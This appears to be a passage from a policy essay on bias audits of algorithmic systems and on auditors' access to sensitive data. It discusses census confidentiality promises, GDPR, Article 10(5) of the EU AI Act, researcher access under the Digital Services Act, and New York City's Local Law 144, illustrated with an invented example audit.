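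It is hard to predict what audits would add to this. A 2008 interview study found that many people misunderstood the phrase "statistical purposes" and expected the government to share their answers with other agencies even after reading that it would not. Stronger assurances of confidentiality can even make people more suspicious. The promise may therefore persuade fewer people than agencies hope. On the other hand, people who already expect an agency to break its promise might not distinguish between sending a regulator eight totals and sending it their files. Companies might also become less willing to answer surveys from an agency whose tables had caused one of them to lose a lawsuit.

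The groups with the most to gain from audits may react differently, but agencies have reason to be careful with them too. The Trump administration has proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and leaving many noncitizens out of the count, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Noncitizens who read about this are unlikely to be reassured by hearing that their data is collected for statistical purposes.

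The argument justifies setting conditions on agencies' role in audits, rather than excluding them from every audit. A law should openly authorise the matching, and people should know about it before they answer. The agency should return only totals, and a separate body should decide what to do with them. Where the law can't meet these conditions, as under the Bureau's present rules, auditors would do better to get the attribute from an independent body that runs no surveys and has made no such promise.

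### Data protection and AI law in the EU

Even a well-designed audit needs someone with the power to grant access to the records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other attributes, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, and research or statistics under a law that provides safeguards. Sex and age are not on the list, so an auditor can compare men with women more easily than she can compare ethnic groups. An auditor who guesses a protected attribute from other data still risks breaching the prohibition, because in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it also covers data that reveal such an attribute indirectly.

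These exceptions allow an auditor to use sensitive data that someone is willing to give her, but they do not oblige the audited organisation to give her any. The people in the records have a right to copies of their own data, which they can pass on to her. If 5% of applicants in the invented audit did so, the auditor would have data on 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. Her margin of error would be about 11 points, too wide to establish a gap of 10 points, even if the people who helped her were typical of their groups.

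Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, process these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to them. The permission therefore helps companies test their own systems, but outside auditors cannot use it to get the data.

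In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026. Neither the original text nor the proposal gives an outside auditor a right to data. Under the Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a technical test. A journalist could take her suspicions to such a body but could not require it to act on them.

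### Vetted researchers and New York's bias audits

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern risks to society as a whole, which include discrimination. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request that the platform must fulfil.

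The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, the regulator decides how the researcher gets access and can require her to work in a secure processing environment, much like a research enclave. This is close to the arrangement that follows from the argument against letting the organisation choose, since the company gets a hearing but a public authority sets the protection.

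The Commission first enforced a separate right in the same law, which gives researchers access to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing that access. It had made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same subject that October. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce access, but it is weak evidence of how well researchers can access confidential records. The law would not help with the invented audit unless the applicants had applied through a very large platform. It does not apply to employers, banks or welfare agencies, and it gives no access to journalists without a research organisation behind them.

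New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools, gives an outside auditor no right to data either. The employer chooses the bias auditor, who must be independent of the tool's makers and users, and everyone else sees only the published summary. That summary can contain more than a statistical agency would release. The city's rules let the auditor leave a category out of the comparison of selection rates if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The subgroup in the invented audit makes up 0.4%. If it were one of the law's categories of race and sex, the auditor could leave it out of the comparison, but the summary would still have to give its number of applicants and selection rate. Anyone could then see that the model selected 25% of the subgroup's 40 applicants, a figure that the Census Bureau's output checkers would have withheld.
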